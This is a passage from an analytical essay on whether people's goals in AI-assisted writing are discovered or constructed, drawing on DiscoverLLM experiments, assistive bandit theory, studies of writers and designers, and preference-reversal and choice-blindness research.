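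Llama made no gain in technical writing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the conventions of news articles, which a draft has to satisfy first. The trained model varied these conventions when it should have followed them. It started behind the untrained model on the first turn and caught up by the fifth, using 11% fewer tokens over the conversation. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Qwen gained about seven points on the same articles.

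Kim and colleagues also classified each Qwen reply in creative writing as offering one thing or several. In 91% of three-turn stretches, the untrained model offered a single draft each time and revised it. The model trained only with SFT offered several options or questions in all three turns in 43% of stretches. A judging model rated its interactivity at 90 out of 100, against 36 for the untrained model, but its discovery score was 34.9, no better than the untrained model's 35.2. The variant with the highest discovery score had the most even mixture of the two kinds of reply. This fits the tree, in which some requirements become available only after the user has settled on an option, so an assistant that never commits to a draft never reaches them.

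### Why clarifying questions did badly

CollabLLM and Llama with written instructions scored below the untrained Llama model in all three domains (in creative writing, for example, CollabLLM scored 37.3 against 38.2). Both mostly asked clarifying questions, which the simulated user couldn't answer. Qwen with the same instructions tended to offer concrete options and did at least as well as its untrained version.

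Much of this result follows from the simulator's rules. Kim and colleagues told the judging model not to count a generic question about a broader aspect as touching a requirement. "What kind of pet would you like?" therefore never counts, while "a cat, a rabbit or a parrot?" counts as a discovery if the tree contains a cat. A model that asks open questions must do badly, because the simulated user is built never to have an answer to them. The written instructions added to the problem by telling the models to ask for clarification whenever a request was unclear and giving "Could you provide more details so I can assist you better?" as the sample question. So the scores show how models perform if users fit the discovery view, but not how many real users do.

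Kim and colleagues also tested their Llama model under less favourable conditions. They recreated CollabLLM's writing task, in which the simulated user has a complete goal. On similarity to the target article, DiscoverLLM scored 0.274, the untrained model 0.239 and CollabLLM 0.214. Training a model to offer possibilities apparently did no harm when the user already knew what they wanted. Kim and colleagues also replaced the model playing the user with GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, and DiscoverLLM still led the best comparison model by 4.4 and 2.8 points. These checks make it unlikely that the gains depend on one particular user simulator. They don't test the tree itself, which stayed the same when the simulated user changed.

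### Seventy-five people

Kim and colleagues also recruited 75 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, all of whom used AI at work at least once a week. Each was randomly assigned to write a story, a poem or a personal essay on a topic chosen from a list. They worked for at least eight turns with the untrained Qwen model, the same model with instructions, or DiscoverLLM, without knowing which.

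At the end, 84% of the people who used DiscoverLLM rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the instructed one. Each group had 25 people, so these percentages represent 21, 20 and 18 people, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. The finished writing was also rated higher on average with DiscoverLLM, and its users were satisfied earlier, by the third turn. They took no longer than the others, and their times varied less.

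The study also left out the comparison that matters most for the discovery view, because CollabLLM was not among its three models. The evidence that helping people discover a goal works better than questioning them about it therefore comes from the simulations. The instructed model is the nearest substitute, and some of its users complained that it "wasted time" before starting.

In their comments, some people wrote that DiscoverLLM "anticipated what I was thinking" or "knew my needs", which is how discovering a goal should feel. But someone who had no view about their story's setting and liked the one the model proposed might say the same, because people often feel that they wanted a thing all along once they have it. Others found the options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised", and one complained that the model had removed an idea entirely when asked to adjust it.

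### A helper for someone still learning their own taste

The idea that a helper should allow for people who are still finding out what they like predates this work. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied it using an assistance game in which neither the person nor the robot knows at the start what each outcome is worth, and the person finds out by trying things.

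A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a standard problem in the study of learning. A player chooses among several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates, and tries to find the good ones without wasting too many pulls on the bad ones. Regret is the loss compared with always pulling the best arm. In the assistive version, the person asks for an arm, and the robot pulls either that one or another. The person sees the payout, but the robot sees only the requests. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a robot helps someone organise a desk. The arms would be possible arrangements, and the payout would be how much the person likes each one.

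If people already know their own taste and only make occasional mistakes, the robot can simply do whatever the person has asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total loss from this rule stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts.

The same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning. Suppose the old desk arrangement is acceptable every day, while a new one is much better on four days out of five and bad on the fifth. The person tries the new one on a bad day and goes back to the old one. If they always pick whatever has worked best so far, they will never ask for the new one again. The robot takes the repeated requests for the old arrangement as evidence of a preference and sets it up every day, becoming more confident with each request. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen, and that a different robot can avoid it as long as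 the person most often asks for what has worked best so far. That robot brings back every option from time to time, less and less often, and otherwise follows the person's most frequent request.

They then simulated people with five different learning strategies, each playing 50 rounds with four arms. A robot with the right model of how the person learned reduced regret for all four imperfect strategies. A robot that assumed the person already knew the payouts led to worse results than having no robot for every strategy except one. For three of the five strategies, this robot's estimate of the payouts was worse after watching five choices than at the start.

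The people who learn best alone are not always the easiest to help. A person who sticks with an arm after a win and switches at random after a loss does badly alone, because they keep abandoning good arms. But a robot can tell from each of their requests exactly whether the last pull won. With the right robot, this strategy had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted player. The essay writer's equivalent would be a blunt yes or no to every draft, which may be more useful to an assistant than a considered reply that mixes reactions to this draft and the last three.

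In a variant where the robot moves first and can either pull an arm or let the person choose, the trained robot acted in three stages. It tried the arms evenly so that the person could form a view of them, then let the person choose for a while, and then repeated what seemed best. When Chan and colleagues trained the robot with people who already knew their taste, it skipped the first stage. Here the reason for showing options first is that people's choices are of little use to the robot until they have something to base them on, whether or not they can say what they want.

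No real people took part, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody has access to the true human learning strategy. This matters because, when simulated people mostly chose the arm that had done best so far but occasionally chose at random, the robot helped only if it had exactly the right model of them. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) considers people who avoid risk, and also leaves more complex behaviour to later work.

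### The end point is still there

Chan and colleagues begin by noting that preferences change with experience, but the payout rates in their model never change. The person just doesn't know them yet. In DiscoverLLM, likewise, the whole tree exists before the user types anything, and I_t grows during the conversation while V stays the same. Both models therefore keep the fixed-target assumption, and only the user's access to the target changes.

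As a result, two assistants can bring the same simulated user to different stages, ending at "cat" with one and "pet" with the other, but never to conflicting goals. No sequence of drafts will make a user who wants a cat content with a dog. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that in practice people may start with no direction and construct their intents entirely through the interaction. They add that their simulated users can appear to do this, but only because a rule stops them from mentioning anything the assistant hasn't brought up.

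Building the tree from a finished piece also turns every notable feature of the piece into a requirement. The writer of the original story might have been just as happy with a spaniel as with a tabby cat, but a story with a spaniel fails in the simulator. An assistant therefore gets no credit for a choice that a real person would have accepted or even preferred.

Researchers work backwards because knowing the end point lets them score the conversation automatically. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes a later simulator that works backwards more openly. The simulator takes a problem with a checkable answer, makes it the user's final request, and constructs a series of earlier intents leading up to it, because collecting and labelling real intents turn by turn would be too expensive.

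Kim and colleagues used their 75 participants' conversations to check the assumption that people keep the wants they discover. A language model flagged conversations that seemed to contain a reversal, and the researchers read each one. They confirmed reversals in four of the 75 conversations (5.3%). One person went from fantasy to a story grounded in reality, and another from free verse to rhyme. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, and the count may be too low because nobody read the unflagged conversations for this purpose. This is still decent evidence that people seldom contradict themselves in a writing task of about 15 minutes, but it is weaker evidence about a thesis or a novel, where the writer has months to change their mind.

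But the count doesn't help decide whether goals are discovered or constructed, because both views predict few reversals. If a person starts with no tone in mind, likes the first decent option and builds on it, the transcript will show requirements being added and none reversed. The count also leaves out people who asked to explore one direction and then switched to another. Kim and colleagues reasonably classify this as browsing, but someone still making up their mind would browse too. The count also misses wishes that people drop without saying so, because the model kept ignoring them or because something else on the screen looked good enough.

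## Third view: the goal is made in the course of the work

On the construction view, the essay writer came to want restraint by working with the drafts. The idea is much older than language models. It comes mostly from researchers who watched writers and designers at work and theorists who doubted that people know what they want before they choose. Some made stronger claims than others, and some of what they wrote fits the discovery view equally well.

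### Writers who change their own goals

In the late 1970s, the rhetoric scholar Linda Flower and the psychologist John Hayes asked people to think aloud while they wrote, then analysed the transcripts. One task was to describe the writers' own jobs for the readers of *Seventeen*, a magazine for teenage girls. *Writing as Problem Solving* (Hayes and Flower, 1980) lists five features that stood out, including that writing is directed at goals, that its processes form a hierarchy, and that the goals may change as a result of the writing. Hayes and Flower built the other four features into a model of how people compose, but left out the change of goals.

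*A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (Flower and Hayes, 1981) gave the idea a central place a year later. Here too, a writer's goals form a hierarchy. The goal of interesting teenagers in one's job might be near the top, with opening on a scene they would recognise below it and finding a first sentence below that. Writers create sub-goals as they need them rather than in advance, and sometimes they change a major goal, or set a new one, because of something they learned by writing. In a pattern that Flower and Hayes call "write and regenerate", the writer produces some text, reads it over and forms new goals in response.

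Suppose the essay writer drafts the passage in which their friend stops answering messages, and realises while writing it that they never asked for the money back. The essay may then change from one hard lesson, about lending to friends, to another, about avoiding awkward conversations.

The people in these studies wrote their own sentences, though. Someone who asks a model for a draft reads it without having composed it, and the protocols don't show whether reading alone has the same effect. Studies of people using generative AI are better evidence on that question. Thinking aloud also captures only conscious thought, so it can't distinguish a taste the writer already had and just noticed from one they just formed. Protocols are therefore good evidence that the goals people state change during the work, but weak evidence about whether the change came from a taste they already had.

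### Problems that come without a test

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, approached the matter through problem solving. A well-structured problem, such as a sliding-tile puzzle, has a definite starting position, a set of permitted moves and a test for whether it has been solved. Designing a house has none of these in complete form, and the architect starts without a definite criterion for judging a proposed design. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) nevertheless argued that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and that computers would need no new kind of problem solving to handle the ill-structured ones. A problem will look ill structured to any solver that works step by step while drawing on a very large memory of possibly relevant information.

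Applied to the essay, this is close to the discovery view. The writer has many opinions about essays in memory, but a seven-word request brings few of them to mind. When the first draft ends by announcing its moral, the writer remembers that they dislike essays that do this and adds a condition. The test for a good essay grows during the work, but every addition comes from an opinion the writer already held.

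Simon went further in the later editions of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, where he discusses designing without final goals. He compares this to oil painting, in which each patch of paint changes the pattern on the canvas, the pattern suggests new goals to the painter, and the new goals lead to more paint. On this account, one function of a goal is to start work that will produce other goals. Chua (2015), in *Design Without Final Goals*, reads Simon as welcoming the unintended consequences of a design and taking them up as new final goals. For example, the essay writer's overemotional second draft might contain one bare sentence about the sum of money involved. The writer likes it and decides that the whole essay should sound that way. Restraint would then have become a goal because of an accident in a draft that was otherwise wrong.

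### A conversation with the material

Donald Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) describes design as a reflective conversation with a situation that "talks back" to the designer. In his best-known example, an architecture student is stuck because the school she is designing won't fit the slope of its site. Her teacher tells her to impose some geometry on the slope, even if it is arbitrary, since she can break it later. He then draws the consequences, judging each as he goes. A gallery that began as a minor feature turns out to matter a great deal.

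The phrase has since spread to research on software for artists. *Mylar* (Chier, Almeda and Hartmann, 2026), a study of a tool for trying out portfolio arrangements, describes makers who gradually develop their goals in response to consequences they could not fully foresee. It says that trial arrangements can "clarify, unsettle, and reshape" what an artist intends. Clarifying an intention fits the discovery view, but reshaping one sounds more like construction.

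Someone following Schön's teacher might tell the essay writer to stop looking for the right tone and adopt any definite form, such as a letter to the friend. The letter would not need to explain the loan, because the friend knows about it, and leaving out the explanations would also remove most of the self-justification. The writer might then drop the letter form but keep the plainness, a goal they formed by trying a form they never wanted.

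### Nine designers and a litter bin

Dorst and Cross (2001) report the most detailed observation of this kind in *Creativity in the design process*. They gave nine industrial designers, each with five to twenty years of professional experience, two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. The designers worked alone and thought aloud. An experimenter sat nearby with prepared information sheets, including client interviews, technical data and a passenger survey, and handed one over whenever a designer asked about its topic. Five design teachers later graded the concepts without being told to favour any one quality.

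None of the nine designers treated the assignment as given. Some started by asking whether they should design afresh or redesign the existing bin, others by deciding whether the manufacturer, the railway, the passengers or the cleaners came first. In the 26th minute, designer 3 considered replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. The designer then realised that the train's toilets were already a disposal system of that kind, and was shocked to learn that they emptied straight onto the track. Changing that became a new goal, and the designer began to sketch a container that would suck in litter and compress it. The teachers gave this concept the highest mark for creativity, 7.6 out of 10.

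In the 20th minute, Designer 4 noticed that the brief used the term litter "system", and added emptying the bins to the task. Later the designer went back to the existing method of emptying and gave up the idea of building the bin into a seat, "because of time pressure". Designer 4's final concept got the highest overall mark, 7.0. People can therefore drop parts of a goal without wanting them any less. Similarly, the essay writer who stops at the third draft because it is late may finish the essay before fully working out the goal.

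Dorst and Cross conclude that creative designers develop the problem and the solution together, rather than settling the problem first. A partial view of the problem suggests a partial solution, which changes how the designer sees the problem, and this continues until the two fit. Experienced designers help the process along by comparing the assignment with what they would expect of such a project and looking for surprises. Students given the same task in an earlier study tried to absorb all the information first. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, a later study of design teams, also found regular episodes of this back and forth, which were associated with expressions of uncertainty.

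One result complicates the construction view. All nine designers had the idea of collecting newspapers separately and believed it was original, but the 21 students in the earlier study had all had it too. The information sheets mentioned in several places that newspapers were a nuisance. They made up 40% of the contents of the bins, passengers left them on the luggage racks, cleaners complained about collecting them, and the railway was thinking about recycling. Anyone who put these facts together would get the idea. So thirty people formed the same new goal, and in a sense it already existed, though in the information sheets and not in their heads.

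The designs still differed. Some designers added a newspaper rack to the bin, and another put a rack on the end wall of each compartment. The shared materials seem to have fixed the broad idea but left the details to each designer. Something similar could happen with essays. If everyone asked the same model for help, many people might arrive at the same tone because they had read similar drafts, and their agreement would not show that they had wanted that tone from the start.

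### Choosing before knowing one's tastes

Unlike a designer, a person writing about their own life has no client to ask, and the organisation theorist James March asked how such a person could choose sensibly. In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, March (1978) says that a rational choice involves two guesses, one about its uncertain consequences and one about the chooser's uncertain future preferences. Theories of bounded rationality, which allow for the limits of human knowledge and calculation, had dealt with the first guess and given the second less attention. The essay writer must guess both how a restrained opening will work out over four pages and whether they will still like restraint when the essay is done.

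March's essay opens with a student who asked, after a lecture on decision theory, whether its procedures might make people's decisions worse. March argues that because the procedures tell people to state their preferences and then act on them, people with vague preferences have to invent precise ones too early. In his view, vagueness about goals can be a form of intelligence. People act partly to discover or construct their preferences.

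In another essay, *The Technology of Foolishness*, March calls the "preexistence of purpose" an article of faith in modern society. This is the belief that people begin with goals, choose in light of them, and can explain their actions only by reference to them. He recommends some deliberate playfulness instead, in which people treat their goals as hypotheses. The essay writer might ask for a comic version they don't expect to like, because reading it could change what they like. But if choices can change tastes, the writer needs some reason to prefer the tastes one choice leads to over those another leads to, and their present taste is a poor guide. Laboratory experiments on preferences formed during choice give some idea of how often people are in this position.

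### What plans are for

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, made a related argument about plans in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She had studied people using a photocopier with a computer-based help system, whose design assumed that users were carrying out a plan and that each action was a step in it. Suchman argued that plans are resources for action but don't specify exactly what people will do. For example, someone about to canoe through rapids might plan to keep left and pass between two large rocks. The plan puts them in a good position to start, but once in the water they respond to the current. On this account, the essay writer's prompt is a starting point, and a model that treated it as a complete specification would repeat the photocopier designers' mistake.

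Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, list Suchman among writers who hold that people form goals through interaction. They also cite the philosopher John Dewey, who held that goals emerge during action as provisional "ends-in-view", which people adjust as they see the results. Suchman's claim is narrower because it is about plans rather than ends. Her canoeist's goal of getting down the river safely never changes.

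### Where construction parts from discovery

All of these authors reject the picture in which a person settles a goal and then carries it out. So do Kim and colleagues, whose simulated users learn what they want from one draft after another. The construction view adds the denial that one particular end point was waiting for the person. It is possible to put this exactly. Let h be the history of an interaction, meaning every draft, question and comment in order, and let G(h) be the set of conditions the person ends up wanting. The discovery view holds that there is a single consistent set V, fixed beforehand, such that

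G(h) ⊆ V for every history h.

In DiscoverLLM, the trees of requirements serve as V. The construction view holds that, for some people and tasks, two histories h₁ and h₂ lead to conflicting goals G(h₁) and G(h₂), so no consistent V can contain both. The essay writer could have come to want a restrained essay or a self-mocking one, and in neither case would they have been wrong about what they really wanted.

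The construction view allows that people have dispositions beforehand, and that these limit which goals a conversation can lead to. The writer might reject a preachy essay however the conversation went. It may well be true that the writer was always disposed to like comedy if they saw comedy first and restraint if they saw restraint first. The construction view would still hold, because that disposition alone doesn't determine which the writer will end up wanting.

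Flower and Hayes come closest to stating outright that the goal does not exist before the work. In *The Cognition of Discovery* (1980), they attack the idea that finished insights lie buried in the writer's mind until the writer finds them, and say that writers make their meanings. They are writing about ideas more than goals, but they treat the writer's goals as part of what the writer makes. Simon's passage on painting implies the same view, since a process with no final goal has no end point that could exist in advance, though his account of ill-structured problems fits the discovery view better. Schön also leans toward the view that goals are made, since his advice to start from an arbitrary discipline makes most sense if another discipline would have led somewhere else.

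March writes of discovering *or* constructing preferences and leaves open which of the two happens. His argument requires only that people don't know their tastes when they choose, which is true on either view. Suchman's claim about plans is compatible with a person discovering a goal, and even with the person having one they could have stated at the outset.

Dorst and Cross are harder to classify. They say that designers "find, discover, or recognise" a structure in the problem, and designer 3's new goal may simply express a long-standing dislike of filth on railway lines. But they end by comparing creative design to evolution, understood as a reaction to surprises rather than a gradual approach to an optimum, which fits the construction view. They were describing how a design develops, though, and nobody repeated the session with the same designer and different information sheets.

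### When the higher goal stays the same

The essay writer wanted a good personal essay about a hard lesson both at the beginning and at the end. A natural objection is that restraint was only a means to that essay, so nobody made a new goal. Flower and Hayes's hierarchy can be read this way, since most of the goals their writers create serve higher goals. Kanwal and Tran, who themselves hold that people construct their preferences, cite research showing that people often keep a goal stable while changing the actions they use to reach it. And all nine designers on the Dutch train project finished with what the brief had asked for, a concept for dealing with litter.

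For some work the objection is right. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes experts using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeatedly varying them and scoring the results. Users typically began with a clear mathematical objective, such as fitting as many unit spheres as possible around another one, and kept revising how they posed the problem to the system. Bäuerle and colleagues treat this as a way of forming intent, and in their sense of the word it is. But whether a new formulation is better than the old one depends on the number of spheres, not on the mathematician's taste.

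"A good personal essay" provides no such count. Unlike Bratman's errand to the bookstore, it leaves the details open, because a restrained essay and a self-mocking one can both be good. The writer needed a further standard to rank the two, and either already had one or acquired it while working. Higher goals sometimes change too, as when the essay about lending money becomes one about avoiding awkward conversations.

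The objector can always name a more general goal that never changed, which is that the writer wanted an essay they would be happy with. But this would be true of any writer after any conversation, so it is no evidence for one view over another, and inferring it would not help a system choose a tone. The reply, however, shows only that the original goal did not determine the tone. A taste for restraint that the writer had held for years could have determined it just as well as one they formed while reading the drafts.

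## What psychology shows about preferences formed on the spot

One conversation can't show whether the essay writer already preferred restraint. But psychologists can test smaller preferences by asking the same person for the same preference in two ways. If the preference existed before the questions, the two answers should agree, apart from occasional errors.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

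Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave this test to 173 students, using pairs of bets. One pair was:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

The expected value of a bet is its average result over many plays. For the long shot, it is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. The two bets have nearly the same expected value, and choosing between them is a matter of taste.

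The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. A student who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it than for the other bet.

Suppose a student chose the safe bet. To price it, they start from the $4 they will almost certainly win, take off a little, and ask for $3.90. To price the long shot, they start from $16, take off much more because they will probably lose, and stop at $7.50. They have now said that they prefer the safe bet and that the long shot is worth nearly twice as much. (I have made up these two prices, but they are typical. On average, the students asked for 7 cents less than the expected value of the safe bets and $3.56 more than that of the long shots.)

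The students chose the safe bet about half the time but asked a higher price for the long shot in 88% of cases. Of these students, 127 (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Random slips can't explain this. If each student had one true ranking and sometimes misreported it, the two kinds of contradiction would be about equally common. Students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), they rated their preference for the safe bet at 3.10 when their prices contradicted it and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it.

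A second experiment, with 49 pairs and buying prices instead of selling prices, produced fewer reversals but helped to explain them. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss, but only 34% of the time when the safe bet did. The size of the losses did not affect their prices, and the size of the winnings affected their prices but not their choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people process the same information differently in the two tasks. When people price a bet, they start from the amount to win and adjust it too little, but they have no such obvious starting point when they choose between bets.

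In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel and made each decision three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven still reversed at least once, and the experimenters then tried to talk them out of it. If gentle persuasion failed, they described a "money pump". The student buys the long shot for $7.50, the value they gave it, and swaps it for the safe bet, which they prefer. They then sell the safe bet back for $3.90. The student has lost $3.60 and owns neither bet, and the experimenter can repeat the process.

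Six students changed their answers after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about the money pump. Two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt. One student said the long shot's value changed when they saw it alone, because "it wasn't being compared with something".

The interviews can support either side. Nine of the eleven interviewees revised their answers on reflection, which might mean they had a more considered preference all along. But they did so under pressure from an experimenter who had told them they were inconsistent, and they might have resolved the inconsistency in either direction.

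### Practice, money and markets

*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, by Lichtenstein and Slovic, reports the same pattern outside the laboratory, among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, even with bets that lose money on average.

The effect was a problem for economists, whose standard theory assumes that choices and prices reflect the same underlying preference. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit the effect as it applied to economics. They varied the method in ways that should have removed it, but it persisted. By their count, reversals were even more common when real money depended on the answers, though economists have since questioned how they counted.

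Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested the effects of money, repetition, feedback and market trading. According to Collins and James (2015), this work reduced how often reversals occur. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals also went in both directions, as mistakes would.

In 1996, Charles Plott drew on such findings to propose the discovered preference hypothesis, an economic version of the discovery view. It holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before their choices reflect them. If so, someone's first answer in a laboratory is a poor guide to what they want, and an effect that is strong with newcomers should weaken with experience.

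The essay writer has fewer chances to learn in this way. In a market, people lose money when their prices are inconsistent, and they see what others will pay. A writer who asks for a comic essay on Monday and a restrained one on Tuesday loses only time, and cannot use other people's bids to work out which request was the mistake. Even in markets, people whose prices converge may have just copied the going rate, and so become consistent without discovering anything about their own tastes.

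### Anchors that lead to orderly answers

An observer can spot preference reversals because they produce contradictions, but some influences on preferences produce none. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments in which an arbitrary number, sometimes taken from a person's social security number, strongly influenced how much people first said a familiar product or simple experience was worth to them. Their later valuations were consistent with the first, and were higher for larger quantities and better quality.

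In an invented example, one person is asked whether they would pay $12 for a bottle of wine, and another whether they would pay $88 for the same bottle. When each is then asked for the most they would pay, the first says $15 and the second $40. For a better bottle, the first offers $20 and the second $55. Each person is consistent, offering about a third more for the better wine. Comparing the two people shows how much their answers depended on the opening price, but anyone who saw only one of them would conclude that that person knew their own taste in wine.

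Ariely and colleagues argue that this is not a rational response to information, that experience with a product doesn't reduce it, and that market forces don't necessarily reduce it either. Their argument contradicts Plott's hypothesis. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes the process as imprinting, in which preferences are malleable until a first decision fixes them for later ones.

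A first draft could have a similar effect. Suppose one person's first draft is extremely emotional, and they ask for less emotion, then a little less. Another person's first draft is cold, and they ask for more warmth twice. Both make sensible, consistent requests, yet they may stop at different places. We could learn from their requests which direction they wanted to move from the draft they had, but much less about where they wanted to end up.

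The evidence for anchoring in valuations has weakened, though. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects on what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods and lotteries. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated one of the original experiments and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The wine example therefore illustrates the theory, but real differences between people may be much smaller. Coherent arbitrariness is still a useful warning that consistent answers can have an arbitrary starting point, whatever the typical size of the effect.

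*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec) reports three studies in which some people had no pre-existing sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. If the same holds for essays, a writer could read an opening paragraph and still not know whether they liked it.

### Reasons for a choice the person did not make

When people explain why they like something, they may be reporting a preference or putting together an explanation afterwards. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested this by showing people pairs of faces and asking which they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the faces, then asked people to explain why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected.

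When researchers swapped the picture of a face that people had chosen for another, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the rest, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, which Johansson and colleagues named choice blindness. According to the British Psychological Society, these reasons were as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as those people gave for their real choices. Johansson said that interviews afterwards confirmed that people had not merely been too embarrassed to speak up. In a follow-up by Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom, which used abstract patterns as well as faces, people often remembered the substitute as the picture they had chosen.

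How often people notice that their choice has been swapped seems to depend on the views they already hold. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) reversed people's answers to a survey on moral questions, and people noticed between a third and a half of the changes. Even so, some defended positions opposite to the ones they had just taken. Pupil measurements by Grassi and colleagues (2025) suggest that some people who say nothing have noticed a swap at some level, so fewer people probably miss a swap than fail to report one.

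Choice blindness is another reason not to take comments such as "knew my needs", from Kim and colleagues' study, as a record of what people wanted beforehand. But people can have a reason for a choice without knowing what it is. For example, a person may consistently prefer certain faces without being able to say what those faces have in common.

Kanwal and Tran review a long line of experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. They add that this happens most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. In the classic design, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, then rate them again. The gap between the two ratings usually grows.

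*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that people's ratings of two options would move apart after they chose between them even if their preferences stayed the same. Suppose a hundred people each rate two posters 6 out of 10. Half like poster A slightly more and half like poster B slightly more, but their ratings are too rough to show it. Everyone takes home the poster they like better. When they rate both again, the new ratings have different errors, but on average they are closer to people's real tastes, say 6.5 for the chosen poster and 5.5 for the other. Choosing seems to have pushed the ratings apart, but it only sorted people by a taste they already had.

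Chen and Risen also had some people rate the items twice before choosing. Between the two ratings, the gap grew in the direction of the choice they later made, so the choice could not have caused it. Choosing may still change preferences, but the usual measure mixes that effect with a selection effect. The same problem affects any study of users who pick one of several drafts and later say they like its style, since they may have picked it because they already liked that style.

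Choice blindness experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which option people believe they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) found that when people were led to believe they had chosen a face they had actually rejected, their later choices moved towards that face. A selection effect would have moved them the other way. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people also confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action, and that this changed their later preferences too. These experiments tested only small preferences about strangers' faces, but they are better evidence than the classic design that believing you chose something can change your preferences.

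### A theory of construction

Paul Slovic brought these findings together in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In his account, people don't have a complete ranking of options in mind. When asked what they prefer, they build an answer from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, and the question itself helps determine which ones do. The best-known example is framing: people respond differently to a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate than to one described as having a 10% mortality rate, though the two descriptions mean the same thing.

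*The Adaptive Decision Maker* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1993) explains how people form preferences on the spot. People have several strategies for choosing, and they pick one to suit the task, balancing the effort it takes against its likely accuracy. They may weigh every feature when they have two options and plenty of time, but with many options or little time they are more likely to eliminate options that fail on one important feature and look closely only at the rest.

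Suppose the essay writer sees three openings. They read each one and decide that the second has the best balance of honesty and control, though it is rather long. If they had seen twelve openings, they might have begun by discarding everything over a hundred words, including that one. The writer has the same opinions about honesty, control and length in both cases, but combines them differently and so prefers a different opening.

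Lichtenstein and Slovic's students also had relatively stable attitudes to winning and losing, but no fixed way of weighing one against the other.

The theory predicts that people construct preferences more when the options are unfamiliar, or when each option is better in a different way and choosing means deciding how much each quality matters. People also have to construct a preference when they have no earlier evaluation to remember. None of these conditions applies when someone buys their usual coffee or wants last month's unpaid invoices from a database.

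An essay that hasn't been written yet meets all three conditions. The writer may have opinions about similar essays but can't have one about this essay. The possible tones also have different strengths. An intimate essay may move readers more but expose the friend, and a restrained one may protect the friend but seem cold. The same is true of an image someone requests. They may know that they want a lighthouse at dusk but never have considered whether they would give up the warm light for a lonelier scene.

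Meeting the conditions makes construction likely but doesn't prove it. Itamar Simonson (2008) argued in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* that researchers had overstated the case for construction and that people also have inherent preferences, including for things they haven't yet encountered. Someone who has never tried a medium pillow can't say whether they will like it, but their neck and the way they sleep largely determine the answer. On this account, experiments show that context can push people between options they find about equally good, but not that it could make people like anything at all.

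The two bets in the table fit Simonson's description, because Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately made the bets' expected values nearly equal. People would probably choose $4 for certain over a one-in-three chance of $5 however they were asked. For the essay, the issue is whether the possible tones are more like the two bets or the pillows. Context could decide between restraint and self-mockery if the writer would find them about equally good, but not if years of reading have left the writer unable to enjoy self-mockery.

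### The same tests on feedback about model outputs

Psychologists have mostly studied preferences formed on the spot using bets, prices and faces. In 2026, two papers applied the psychologists' tests to the judgments of AI outputs that developers collect for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people rate or compare a model's responses, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to get high scores from it. The method assumes that each judgment expresses a preference that the person holds.

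In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot responses, in which someone gave the same response from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a response to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

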